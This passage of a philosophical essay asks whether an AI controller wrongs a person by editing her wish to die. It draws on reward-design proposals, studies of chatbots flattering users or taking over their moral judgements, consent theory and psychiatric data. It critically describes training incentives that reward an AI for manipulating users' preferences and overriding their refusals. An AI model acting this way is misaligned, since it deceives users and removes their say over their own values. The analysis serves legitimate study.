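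An obvious objection is that the model leaves out the most important fact about Ben, that he is ill. The researchers accept that their argument depends partly on incomplete descriptions, but they think that in practice nobody will include everything that matters. A designer could go by the recovered Ben and the original Ana. This would give the answer many people want, but that answer would come from the designer's views about illness and judgement rather than from the scores.

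#### Requiring every self to agree

*ParetoUD* starts from a condition that Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π meets this condition only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the total score the person would expect to give in state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it cannot improve for one self without making it worse for another. Each self compares only its own scores, so nobody has to put the original Ana's −30 on the same scale as the edited Ana's +10.

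This rule forbids editing Ana, because the original Ana rates the edit below release. It also forbids treating Ben, because the depressed Ben rates treatment below no treatment. It works better for Carla, because the controller may provide company and control over her own care if she would welcome them now and still be glad of them later. The controller may not edit her instead if the present Carla would object.

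The drawback is that the rule often forbids any action. Carroll and colleagues report that doing nothing is the only acceptable policy in both Bob's and Diana's cases.

The rule also depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. So far it has meant releasing Ana. Suppose instead that she cannot die without the controller's help, so that doing nothing keeps her alive with her wish intact. The rule still forbids the edit, because the original Ana rates it as worse than staying alive unedited. But it also forbids releasing her, because the edited Ana would rate every year of life at +10 and would object. Ana would have to stay alive against her wish even though the edited Ana does not exist, because the definition counts every self that the controller could bring about.

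#### Going by how the person would have changed

Natural shifts reward could tell Ana and Ben apart, because it uses a forecast as well as the scores. Each year, the system goes by the judgement of the self who would have existed in that year if it had done nothing. If there is a probability p that the person would by then have come to want to live, the expected score for each later year is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

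This is positive only if p is more than one half. If Ben had an 80% chance of recovering without treatment, each later year would score +6, and treating him would be worthwhile from the seventh year. If Ana had a 5% chance of changing her mind, each later year would score −9, and the controller would never edit her.

Many people want these answers, but the answers depend on three assumptions. The first is that someone can forecast how a person's wishes would develop. The Australian study of men with a history of suicidal thoughts is at best a rough guide to Ben's chances without treatment. But slightly fewer than half of the men with significant depressive symptoms stayed free of such thoughts. If Ben's chances were the same, the score for each later year would be slightly negative, and he would go untreated under the rule.

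The second assumption is that natural change is a good guide to what should happen. Under this rule, patients who would never recover unaided would get no treatment even if a cure existed, though they may need it most.

The third assumption is that the person would still be alive to judge. If Ana will die this year unless the controller acts, no later Ana could judge. Applying the rule would then mean imagining her alive and unedited for as far ahead as the controller looks. It would also mean imagining her free of the controller's influence, which is hard if the controller has arranged her surroundings for centuries. According to *Constructive Alignment*, even asking people what they prefer helps form their preferences.

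### Evidence from chatbots

No existing system edits people's desires directly. Most evidence on how AI affects people's values comes from conversations, where people can still think about what they read and reject it.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods already resemble some of their eight objectives. Some recommendation systems learn to collect as many clicks as possible over time, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, which is close to real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of different replies. People choose between the replies after reading them, when they may already have been affected by them, so this is closer to final reward and may encourage flattery. The researchers say that these parallels rely on simplifications, and their examples are too simple to show how strong the incentives are in practice.

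Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for effects of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They classified the conversations with another Claude model, whose ratings were usually close to human ones. Among other things, they looked for conversations that could distort a user's value judgements because the user left moral judgements to the chatbot. In typical cases, users repeatedly asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and Claude called a partner "toxic" or told the user to leave. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely pushed back. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

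The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgements. Finding none is only weak evidence that chatbots don't change people's values. The method can detect a changed value judgement only if the user notices it and complains in the same conversation, and a person whose values had changed completely would have no complaint. Most users who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

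If users like being influenced, training on their ratings could encourage it. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted or judged against their own values. This suggests that users may mark down influence they come to regret, but not influence they never notice. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies.

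Instead of training a chatbot on these ratings, the researchers tested a preference model, a system that scores replies during training in place of human judgement. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and let the preference model choose the best. Choosing from more replies made little difference to how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgement, so this preference model neither encouraged the behaviour much nor discouraged it.

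About one in 300 of these conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, and a notable number of the conversations with vulnerable users included passive thoughts of suicide. Sharma and colleagues say safety and support should come before empowerment for people in acute crisis. That seems right for Ben, and it means a good chatbot would sometimes try to influence a person's wish to die, for example by encouraging them to get help.

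*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants respect unusual values. It gave 25 models 500 invented messages from users who cared about something odd, such as palindromes, and had to choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. Models scored well if they accepted the odd value and badly if they steered the user towards the ordinary benefit. The average score was 42.1%. Meta's models averaged 56.2% and Anthropic's 25.1%, although Anthropic's did best across all six behaviours in the benchmark taken together.

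A low score does not show that a model manipulates people. An assistant that openly points out how much money a user would lose is giving them a reason, which they can reject. Ana's wish is also unusual, and she too would be giving up something most people value. But Sturgeon and colleagues deliberately chose harmless values and looked only at single replies, so their tests cannot show how an assistant would respond to her or how it might affect her values over years of conversation. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

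### Proposals to govern how preferences change

*Constructive Alignment* proposes that designers should manage how AI systems change people's preferences instead of trying to satisfy fixed ones. Besides the limits on the size of a change described earlier, it asks that people endorse the changes on reflection, that the changes rest on accurate beliefs, and that they leave people more able to act. It also divides preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and long-term commitments, and abstract values. A system that tracked only immediate wants could report that Ana had become happier without detecting that it had overturned a commitment she had held for decades.

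The paper notes that societies already try to change some preferences deliberately, such as the desire to smoke, and that medical ethics distinguishes autonomous preferences from those that illness or coercion produces. This distinction would give a system grounds for treating Ben and Ana differently, which their scores alone would not. The endorsement requirement is harder to apply because Ana rejects the edit beforehand, but the edit could make her endorse it afterwards.

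### Controllers without this incentive

The incentive argument does not apply to every controller. A doctor may treat Ben because she wants him to get well, even if he gives her a terrible rating. A benevolent controller might edit Ana because it believed her life was good and she was wrong to want to end it. In that case, removing satisfaction scores from its training would not protect her. Not every attempt to influence someone is suspect, either. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence is the purpose of some systems, such as therapy chatbots.

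Legal duties could also give a controller a motive. If one law required it to keep everyone in its care alive and another forbade it to keep anyone alive against their will, editing Ana might be the only way to obey both. Legislators could prevent this by also banning edits without prior consent.

Designers could also build a controller that does not try to maximise satisfaction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its social role, such as those for a good assistant. It also denies that a rational system has to maximise a single total score. If the controller followed the norms of medicine, it would need Ana's consent before changing her desires, however many contented years the change would give her.

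Her protection would then depend on the norms. Tan and colleagues think that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its norms. A society that thought nobody should ever want to die could agree on norms that required the controller to edit her desires.

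## Does consent given after the edit count?

Suppose the controller edits Ana without asking her. A year later she enjoys her life and tells a friend that she is grateful for the edit. This is *retrospective endorsement*, or approval of an intervention after it has taken place. Such approval sometimes counts in an intervention's favour, but not if the intervention would have made the person approve of it whether or not it was right.

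### Before, during and after

Nobody in this debate disputes that consent given before an act can make the act permissible. If Ana understood the procedure, felt no pressure and asked the controller to remove her wish to die, the edit would be much like the drug that Ben asks for.

Consent during an act matters mainly because the person can still withdraw it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, points out that if a woman agreed to sex yesterday and refuses now, anyone who goes ahead rapes her. An edit that took months would complicate this, because the person giving consent would change along the way. Ana might agree to a small first adjustment out of curiosity. By the tenth week she might welcome the rest, but only because of the changes the controller had made in the first nine.

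In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that consent given afterwards could help to justify parents' interfering with their children for the children's own good. He described this parental paternalism as a wager that the child will one day see that the restrictions were wise. Rosemary Carter extended the idea in 1977. On her account, a person's consent can justify interfering with them if they give it beforehand, if they give it afterwards, or if they would give it afterwards when asked or told something relevant. Taken on its own, the last condition would let a controller justify the edit without ever asking Ana, because the edited Ana would consent if asked.

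Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, objected that people keep a right until they give it up. If Ana had a right on Monday not to be edited, it is hard to see how her consent a year later could have removed it on Monday. In a 1986 book he added that lightning might kill a person before they could consent, so whether the interference was permissible would depend on luck.

Chwang replies that consenting to something is different from wanting it or being grateful for it. People who consent to something don't mind it, in the sense that they give up any claim to compensation, and they can do this after the event. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and only then asked permission. Chwang had no wish for the draft to be cited, but told the student that he didn't mind. Luck can affect consent given beforehand too, since someone might trick a surgeon into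 thinking that a patient had agreed. We can judge the surgeon by what the patient really said or by what the surgeon had reason to believe, but Chwang thinks we should use the same standard for people who rely on later consent.

### The case for later consent

John Stuart Mill imagined an officer who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. Mill thought the officer would be justified in seizing the man and turning him back. According to Chwang, this is because the officer can confidently expect the man not to mind afterwards. Many wishes to die pass. In the Australian study of men who had once had suicidal thoughts, about two-thirds reported none in the later surveys. If someone had stopped one of these men from dying, he might well have been glad of it for the rest of his life.

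The argument seems even stronger after the controller has edited Ana. She used to object, but now she approves, and she has friends and plans that she would otherwise have missed. Anyone who complains on behalf of the earlier Ana has to explain why a wish that nobody now holds should outweigh the present Ana's.

The edited Ana's consent does matter for the future. Her wishes should decide what happens to her from now on, and it would be wrong to restore her wish to die against her will. But her agreeing to keep the edit does not amount to permission to have made it. The philosopher C. L. Ten separates past and future interference in a similar way in the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*. If the man on the bridge condemns the officer, further interference becomes wrong, but the original interference was still justified as long as nobody knew at the time that he would object. Ten is defending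 *weak paternalism*, which allows interference only when something has substantially impaired the person's decision. That would not cover Ana, because her decision was not impaired, but it could cover Ben even if he never thanked his doctors.

### What involuntary patients say afterwards

Psychiatrists have defended admitting people to hospital against their will on the grounds that patients who refuse while they are ill will later agree that they needed it, and may even be grateful. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory.

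Researchers have tested this by interviewing patients again after treatment. *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner and colleagues, 1999) covers voluntary and involuntary patients at two American hospitals. *Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues) covers involuntary patients in eleven European countries, and a related national study covers 22 hospitals in England.

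| Where | First interviewed | Interviewed again | When | Share who agreed with the admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 433 | 267 (62%) | 4 to 8 weeks after discharge | 52% of the 64 who had first said they did not need hospital |
| Eleven European countries | 2,326 | 1,809 (78%) | 1 month after admission | 55% |
| Eleven European countries | 2,326 | 1,613 (69%) | 3 months after admission | 63% |
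| England | 778 | 396 (51%) | 1 year after admission | 40% |

The American figure is the most direct test of Stone's theory, because it covers only people who had said at admission that they did not need hospital. But 41% of the patients who said so had entered voluntarily. Among involuntary patients who had seen no need for hospital, 61% still saw none afterwards. (The paper gives slightly different follow-up figures in its methods section: 270 patients, after two to six weeks.)

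Priebe and colleagues asked patients in Europe to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and counted anything above 5 as agreement. After three months, 24% of patients gave a 10 and 13% gave a 0. The share who agreed ranged from 46% to 86% between countries. Views were most negative in England, while Slovakia had some of the most positive. Differences in patients' diagnoses and symptoms did not explain the variation between countries, so a patient's later approval may depend partly on the country's law or on how staff behave.

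The English researchers identified 1,570 eligible patients but interviewed about a quarter of them a year later. About 10% of all eligible patients are known to have agreed with their admission. If everyone the researchers missed had also agreed, the share would have been about 85%. The researchers thought the true figure might be lower than 40%.

Patients can also agree that they needed to be in hospital without being grateful. Gardner and colleagues found that patients did not come to think, after discharge, that they had been coerced less or treated more fairly, and so considered "thank you" a somewhat misleading name for the theory. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a South African study, two-thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased about the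 admission. Katsakou and colleagues describe patients who believed that hospital had averted further harm but thought that a shorter voluntary stay or less coercive care in the community might have been enough.

These patients are not a close match for Ben. Most of those in the European study had schizophrenia, and only about one in six of those followed up had a mood disorder such as depression. Since patients with schizophrenia viewed their admission less favorably than others did, people like Ben may agree more often than the overall figures suggest.

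### Dax Cowart

In 1973 a propane explosion in East Texas left Dax Cowart, then in his mid-twenties, with severe burns. He repeatedly asked his doctors to stop the extremely painful treatment and let him die. According to Winslade's *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)*, the doctors overrode these requests because they did not think him competent to decide. But a psychiatrist had judged him capable of making his own medical decisions, and Winslade considers that capacity obvious in hindsight. In the 1974 documentary *Please Let Me Die*, Cowart argues his case calmly despite being heavily medicated.

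The doctors kept treating him and he survived. He became a lawyer, campaigned for patients' rights and died of cancer in 2019, aged 71. He said that he was glad to be alive, but that his doctors should have respected his refusals and let him die.

These statements are consistent, because Cowart was glad about the life he went on to have but objected to other people deciding whether he would have it. Another patient might have survived the same treatment and concluded that the doctors were right to overrule him. One man's view cannot show which reaction is more common, but it shows that "I am glad it happened" does not imply "you were entitled to do it".

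Cowart could hold both views because his doctors treated his burns without editing his values, so he remained free to resent them for it. A controller could edit Ana so that she was glad to be alive and also believed that the controller had been entitled to edit her. She would then have no complaint like Cowart's, but only because the edit had removed her objection.

### Reasonable gladness about a bad choice

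Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains how someone can reasonably be glad about a choice they should not have made. She imagines a fourteen-year-old girl considering having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and reasonably be glad she had it. But she does not love the child yet, so her future gladness is no reason to conceive now. By contrast, if Harman expects to be glad tomorrow that she worked on her paper instead of going to a film, that is a good sign that working is the better choice.

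Ana could be in the same position as the young mother. She might have made friends since the edit, and she could reasonably be glad that she lived to meet them. This would not show that the controller should have edited her.

Ana's gladness might also be worth less than the mother's. Harman imagines a drug that warps people's view of the world, so that they make terrible choices and feel happy about those choices and having taken the drug. She calls this gladness unreasonable and would not treat it as a reason to take the drug. Ana's gladness could be like the mother's if the edit only kept her alive long enough to form new attachments, or like the drug takers' if the edit directly made her approve.

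Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, applies similar reasoning to decisions made for other people. She retells a supposedly true story about an old circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The old man approved of what his father had done. Howard says the father's mistake would be to consider only how his son would feel with his legs broken, and not how he would feel if they had been left alone. Predicted approval can help justify a decision only if we compare all the relevant futures.

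If the controller lets Ana die, she cannot be glad about it afterward, so the comparison must also include a future in which she stays alive without being edited. In that future, she objects to the edit.

### Why engineered approval is not evidence

Chwang thinks that later consent can make an act permissible. A more modest view is that it can be evidence that the act was reasonable. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, takes this view of involuntary treatment. He thinks that patients' later approval does not cancel their refusals, but may show that doctors were right not to give those refusals too much weight.

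Approval is evidence that an intervention was justified only if people are more likely to approve of justified interventions than of unjustified ones. If J is the claim that the intervention was justified and A is the person's later approval, Bayes' rule gives

P(J | A) = P(A | J) P(J) / [P(A | J) P(J) + P(A | not J) P(not J)]

Suppose, for illustration, that we initially think there is a 50% chance that an ordinary treatment was justified, and that 80% of patients approve afterwards when it was justified and 30% when it was not. If a patient approves, the probability that the treatment was justified rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%. If the patient objects, it falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.35), or about 22%.

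Suppose a controller's edit makes 99% of people approve, whether or not it was justified. If the probability that the edit was justified was 50% beforehand, it is still 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.495) = 50% after Ana approves. It would also stay at 50% if she objected, because her objection would show only that the edit had not worked properly.

If the controller edited a million people and reported that 99% were content, we would know that its edits were effective, but not whether it should have made them. Ana's sincerity would not help answer that question either. She might give excellent reasons for thinking that her life is worth living. Her friends could judge those reasons on their merits, as they would a stranger's, but the fact that she finds them convincing would add no support.

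Engineered approval is not valid permission either. Chwang rejects consent produced by brainwashing because it bypasses the person's rational processes, and he thinks the person's earlier opinion should count for more. He adds that brainwashing someone into consenting in advance would be just as bad. He does not say exactly which causes make consent worthless, and ordinary upbringing is a difficult case, because parents restrict their children and also teach them the values that later lead them to approve of the restrictions. But children often have no settled view for their parents to overrule, whereas Ana had one for decades. It makes no difference here whether her new contentment is also an adaptive preference.

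Chwang also thinks that when something as intimate as sex is at stake, a refusal should usually outweigh consent given at another time. It would be odd to give Ana less protection against someone who wants to change what she cares about.

### Treatment changes the judge too

This argument might seem to prove too much. If Ben recovers after a treatment he refused and then thanks his doctors, his approval is partly a product of how the treatment changed his mood and outlook, so perhaps it is worthless too.

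Approval from someone whose judgement the treatment has changed is weaker evidence than approval from someone whose judgement it left alone. But doctors who treat depression are not trying to produce approval, and the hospital studies suggest that psychiatric treatment does not reliably produce it. Gardner and colleagues considered whether a brighter mood had made patients more positive about everything to do with their admission. They found no sign of this, because patients' ratings of coercion and fairness did not improve. The patients seem to have changed their minds about whether they needed hospital while remaining able to criticise how they were admitted.

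Some patients' later agreement also came partly from what they already believed. Of 39 patients who said at admission that they had a mental illness but did not need hospital, 25 later changed their minds about needing it. Only eight of the 23 who denied both the illness and the need for hospital later decided that they had needed it. The researchers suggest that some patients may have been ambivalent all along, and more willing to say so once nobody was pressing them. An edit could make Ana approve even if she had no such doubt beforehand.

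But even mixed answers do not show that patients are more likely to approve when their treatment was justified. Priebe and colleagues found an overall approval rate of 55% after one month. If half of all admissions were justified, that rate could come from 80% approval among justified admissions and 30% among the rest, or from 55% in both groups, in which case approval would be no evidence that an admission was justified. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart only if they knew which admissions were justified, and Gardner and colleagues had no way of identifying the mistaken ones.

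The indirect evidence on this is mixed. In England, patients who were functioning worse at admission were more likely to think a year later that their admission had been justified, which fits the idea that approval reflects need. But in the American study, the patients who changed their minds were no more severely ill at admission than those who did not. Ben's thanks would therefore be modest evidence at best, and his doctors would also need independent signs that his illness had distorted his judgement and that treatment had restored it.

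### Permission given in advance

Permission given before an edit avoids the problem of engineered approval, because it comes from someone whom the controller has not yet changed. While he is well, Ben might ask his doctors to treat any future depression even if he refuses at the time, and they would have good reason to follow that request. Ana's case is harder. Suppose that at 30 she asked the controller to remove any later wish to die. Chwang discusses two proposals for choosing between a person's conflicting decisions. The philosopher Joel Feinberg favoured the most voluntary decision and thought that the earlier one should perhaps win a tie. Dworkin suggested that people can make their own later dissent ineffective by explicitly ruling it out in advance. Either proposal could bind Ana to what she said at 30. Chwang doubts that such rules always work, and asks whether a mildly senile person's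 agreement when she was well would allow anyone to end her life if she no longer wants to die. Ana's early request is open to similar doubt. At 30 she could only imagine having had enough of life after several centuries, and now she knows what it is like. Nothing has impaired her judgement since then, so the controller should respect her present refusal.

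## Is the new contentment an adaptive preference?

Strictly speaking, the new contentment is usually not an adaptive preference. People form an adaptive preference when they stop wanting something because they cannot have it, whereas Ana could have died as she wished until the controller changed her wish. But philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with adaptive preferences, and some of their explanations apply to Ana too, though others do not. By one well-known test, her new wish to live might be entirely her own, provided that the controller had told her about the edit.

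### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. The title refers to the fable of a fox who stops wanting some grapes because he believes they are out of reach. The fox does not notice that this belief, rather than any change in the grapes, altered his preference. Elster contrasted this with *character planning*, in which people who know their options are limited deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics did. He thought that character planning could be autonomous and that the fox's change in preference was not.

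*False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) narrows the definition with the example of a teenager who would most like to compose great music but has the talent only for a career in philosophy. If she chooses philosophy over law, she has not adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. Nor has she adapted if she learns that a composer's life would mean losing her friends and decides it is not worth it. She has adapted only if she comes to prefer philosophy even to being a great composer, and does so because she cannot be one.

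The edited Ana does not fit this definition, because no option that she wanted was out of reach. She has not planned her character either, but Elster's descriptions of character planning make this hard to show. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds several such descriptions in Elster's book. Elster describes character planning as a conscious strategy, but an edit is also a conscious strategy, though the controller's rather than Ana's. He describes adaptation as unconscious, but our wants, including those for food and sleep, are mostly shaped unconsciously. He also describes character planning as a person's higher-level preferences shaping the lower ones. A controller could bring that about by editing Ana's opinion of her wish to die and leaving her to suppress the wish herself.

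The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used the idea of adaptation to criticize the common practice of measuring welfare by how far people get what they want. Someone who has been poor or subordinate for years may have stopped wanting more, so the measure will show little wrong. Sen and Nussbaum argued that we should look instead at what people are able to do and be. Their argument fits Carla better than Ana. An edited Carla would say she was satisfied, though she would be as lonely and dependent as before. Ana was healthy and free before the edit and still is, so her contentment hides no deprivation of this kind.

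### What might be wrong with such preferences

Colburn objects to adaptive preferences because their causes have to stay hidden. For him, autonomy means deciding for yourself what is valuable and living by that decision, and you do not decide for yourself if you are under *covert influence*. An influence is covert when it could not explain your preference if you knew about it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People in the audience start to want ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious. Similarly, the fox could not go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because he could not reach them.

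A secret edit could work the same way. Ana might say she wants to live because of her friends, while the controller knows she had the same friends when she wanted to die. If her new wish depends on her not knowing about the edit, it is not autonomous by Colburn's test. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with covertly acquired preferences.

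The philosopher Serene Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person could probably be brought to give it up in better conditions. A standard example is a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, in a community that expects this of women. The edited Carla would fit Khader's definition if she were content with her isolation but would change her mind once she had some company. The edited Ana would not, because wanting a long and healthy life does not conflict with flourishing.

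Enoch objects that the content of such preferences cannot explain why they fall short of autonomy. A woman might go hungry out of pure love in a society where nobody expected her to, and that choice could be her own. And if someone uses unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference is still not fully that person's own. A benevolent controller that edited Ana's desire because it thought she was wrong to want to die would be doing this. Khader could fairly answer that she wants to help people who work with deprived communities judge when to question what they hear, not to explain autonomy. Ana is also not deprived.

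Enoch's own explanation is that a preference is not autonomous if an injustice to the person shaped it. The fox in the fable is merely unlucky that he can't reach the grapes. But if the grapes were his and within reach, and he stopped wanting them because someone stole them, Enoch would say that his new preference was not autonomous.

Ana's case looks easy for Enoch, because the controller overrode her refusal and nothing else made her want to live. He thinks that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the larger its part in producing the preference. But he adds that the injustice cannot be defined as the damage to that same preference's autonomy, since that would be circular. So we need a wrong that the controller had already committed when the new wish appeared. There is one, because the controller had ignored Ana's decision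 about what should happen to her. This also explains why Ben's recovery on a drug he asked for raises no doubt about whether his new wishes are his own, since nobody wronged him. The same reasoning might cast doubt on some wishes to die, including Carla's, if unjust treatment produced them.

In *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, quotes his test, that a preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. How she acquired it does not matter, as long as she can autonomously keep it. The edited Ana would probably pass this test. It seems right as advice to her, since it would be strange to tell her to stop enjoying her life because of how the enjoyment began. But it can't guide the controller, because the edit also changed the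 person who does the appraising.

Dale Dorsey, another philosopher, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are troubling. Breakey mentions an example from Nussbaum that supports Dorsey. Children who wish they could fly are better off for outgrowing the wish. They have adapted to a limit, as the fox has, and nobody minds. If Dorsey is right, whether Ana's new wish counts as adaptive has no bearing on whether the controller wronged her, and we would have to look at what the controller did.

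### Telling Ana about the edit

Colburn's test depends on concealment, so a controller might hope to pass it by being open. Suppose it tells Ana the day after the edit exactly what it did. Colburn, following Crisp, says that people who learn that the cinema planted their desire for ice cream may keep the desire, but that the explanation for it has to change. They may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they may reject the desire, which then becomes an unwanted craving. Ana could likewise find good reasons to live, or she could feel that her desire to live is foreign and that she cannot get rid of it.

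Ana might also do neither. She could say that she wants to live because the controller made her want to, and that she does not mind. Nothing is hidden from her now, and if she thinks about it, she judges that her life is worth living. In 2011, Colburn left open whether the absence of covert influence is enough to make a preference independent. But in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn proposes that a preference is authentic if and only if it has no covert explanation. By that standard, Ana's desire to live would be authentic.

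This does not make an openly announced edit acceptable. An edit that wore off as soon as Ana heard about it would fail Colburn's test, while one strong enough to survive anything she learned would pass, so a controller that wanted to pass would have a reason to edit her more thoroughly. Announcing the edit beforehand is better than announcing it afterwards because Ana could then argue, ask others for help or try to get away, but she gains only advance notice if none of these would stop the controller.

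Colburn suggests a better test in a footnote. Someone who has tried and failed to change their own character might ask an expert to change it using covert techniques. The expert hides the techniques, but the person chose to have them used. In the openly announced edit, the controller hides nothing from Ana, but she has no say in it. Most people would rather be in that person's position than in Ana's, which suggests that who chose the change matters more than whether the person being changed can see how it works.

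Colburn's definition of autonomy also requires that people live by what they have decided is valuable. Ana had decided that her life was complete. Even if her new desire to live is authentic, the controller prevented her from acting on her earlier decision.

### Why an edit is not an adaptation

The comparison with the fox is most misleading about who makes the change. The fox changes his own mind, however badly, whereas someone else changes the edited person's desires. The fox also has a reason of sorts, since it is unpleasant to want grapes he cannot have. Enoch suggests that this is the wrong kind of reason. The fox's relief does not show that the grapes are sour, just as an offer of money to believe that the number of stars is even does not show that it is. But the relief is still the fox's own, and it is what moves him to change his mind.

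Ana lacked even this kind of reason. Her wish to die did not frustrate her, because she could have acted on it. If the controller edited her to raise her satisfaction score, then the controller, not Ana, was responding to the advantages of her having a different desire.

The usual defence of adaptation therefore does not help the controller. Breakey defends what he calls *Hellenistic adaptation*, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who taught that it is unwise to keep desires we are unlikely to satisfy. Such desires bring disappointment, anxiety about the future and the discomfort of wanting, and they get in the way of our other aims. Finding that a desire is hopeless can also prompt us to reconsider what is worthwhile. These arguments apply only when a desire is out of reach or would take too much sacrifice to pursue. Neither was true of Ana's desire, and the edit did not prompt her to reconsider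 anything.

In one respect Ana's case is also easier to judge than ordinary ones. Symons and Pennings (2024), in *First among equals?*, argue that it is very hard to draw a principled line between normal preferences and preferences that rest on social injustice, especially one that doctors could use. Carla's doctors would face this difficulty, because her upbringing, illness and carers have all shaped what she wants, and nobody can say how much each contributed. In Ana's case, a particular controller changed her desires on a particular day, and without that change she would still want to die.

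### When the exit closes first

Ana would be much more like the fox if the controller left her mind alone but made it impossible for her to die, and her wish to die then faded by itself. She would be adapting to a real limit, although the controller might have imposed that limit because it expected her to adapt.

If Ana stopped asking to die, she might still want to. Breakey distinguishes five ways people's preferences respond to their circumstances, and any of them could explain why she stopped asking.

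| What happens to Ana | Does she still want to die? |
|---|---|
| She comes to believe that it is morally wrong to want to die | Yes, but she resists the wish |
| She concludes that her wishes make no difference to anything | Yes, but the wish no longer moves her to act |
| She lets the wish go because holding on to it makes her unhappy | No |
| She persuades herself, without evidence, that death is undesirable | No, but only because of a belief that she has no grounds for |
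| She gets into the habit of dwelling on what is bad about death | Yes, underneath the dislike |

A controller that counted requests to die would treat all five as successes, but in three of them Ana would still want to die. Breakey thinks that if something becomes available, people who have merely worked up a dislike for it will soon admit that they always wanted it. The edited Ana also differs from the fox in that she would go on wanting to live even though death was available to her the whole time.

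If Ana concluded that her wishes made no difference, she would be showing what psychologists call learned helplessness. Breakey says that people in this state are resigned, not happy. He suggests that when people become helpless instead of adapting, they may lack something that everyone needs, such as control over some part of their lives. If nobody in Ana's position ever made peace with losing the option to die, that would be weak evidence that control over one's own death is such a need, since people may also fail to adapt to losing things they could do without.

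Ana might also make the best of her situation without changing her mind about dying. She might take up gardening because she is going to be there anyway. Enoch points out that people who choose the best of several bad options consent to that option over the others, but not to having only those options. If Ana agreed to garden instead of doing nothing, that would not mean she had agreed to lose the option of dying.

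Suppose instead that she really does come to want to live. If she was entitled to an exit, then the controller acted unjustly in taking it from her, and on Enoch's account her new wish may not be autonomous. But he accepts that an injustice can cause a preference without making it non-autonomous. If a kidnapper locked him in a room with a piano for years, he might come to love playing, and he thinks this love could be fully his own after his release because the injustice of the kidnapping would be incidental to it. He admits that he cannot say exactly when an injustice that causes a preference leaves it autonomous.

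Ana could be like the kidnapper's victim or like the fox. If she wants to live because of people she met after the controller took away her option to die, the controller only gave her time, much as the kidnapper happened to provide a piano. If she wants to live because wanting something she could not have had become unbearable, she is like the fox who stopped wanting the grapes he could not reach. Her case is harder than the piano player's in one respect, because her new preference is about the option she lost, whereas his has nothing to do with being locked up.

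The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would ask how much room she had to make up her own mind. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), he describes Holt, who has never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from a partner and from society. Looking after the child forces Holt to pay attention to it, and play that once seemed dull comes to seem like a way to bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective. He thinks consent is not fully effective when people have learned to be self-denying because their families punish them for wanting anything for themselves, since the punishment leaves them little room to decide, and he says involuntary hypnosis would leave them none.

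Editing Ana would be like hypnosis. Closing her exit could be more like what happened to Holt, if she spent the extra time paying attention to her life and drew her own conclusions. After several centuries, though, she may have little left to notice in it. And even if her new wish were fully her own, that would not entitle the controller to close the exit, just as Holt's love for the child does not mean that Holt's partner was entitled to pressure Holt.

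### Consent shaped by a wrong

Whether the controller edited Ana or closed her exit, it might ask the contented Ana to agree to what it did. Enoch gives a reason why her agreement should not excuse it. Suppose the musical teenager turns to philosophy because someone lied to her about her talent, and she then lets you take her instruments. Enoch thinks her permission may not have the full force of consent, whether or not you were the liar. If someone else lied, you may have no way of knowing that anything was wrong, but the liar knows and could hardly use her permission as a defence.

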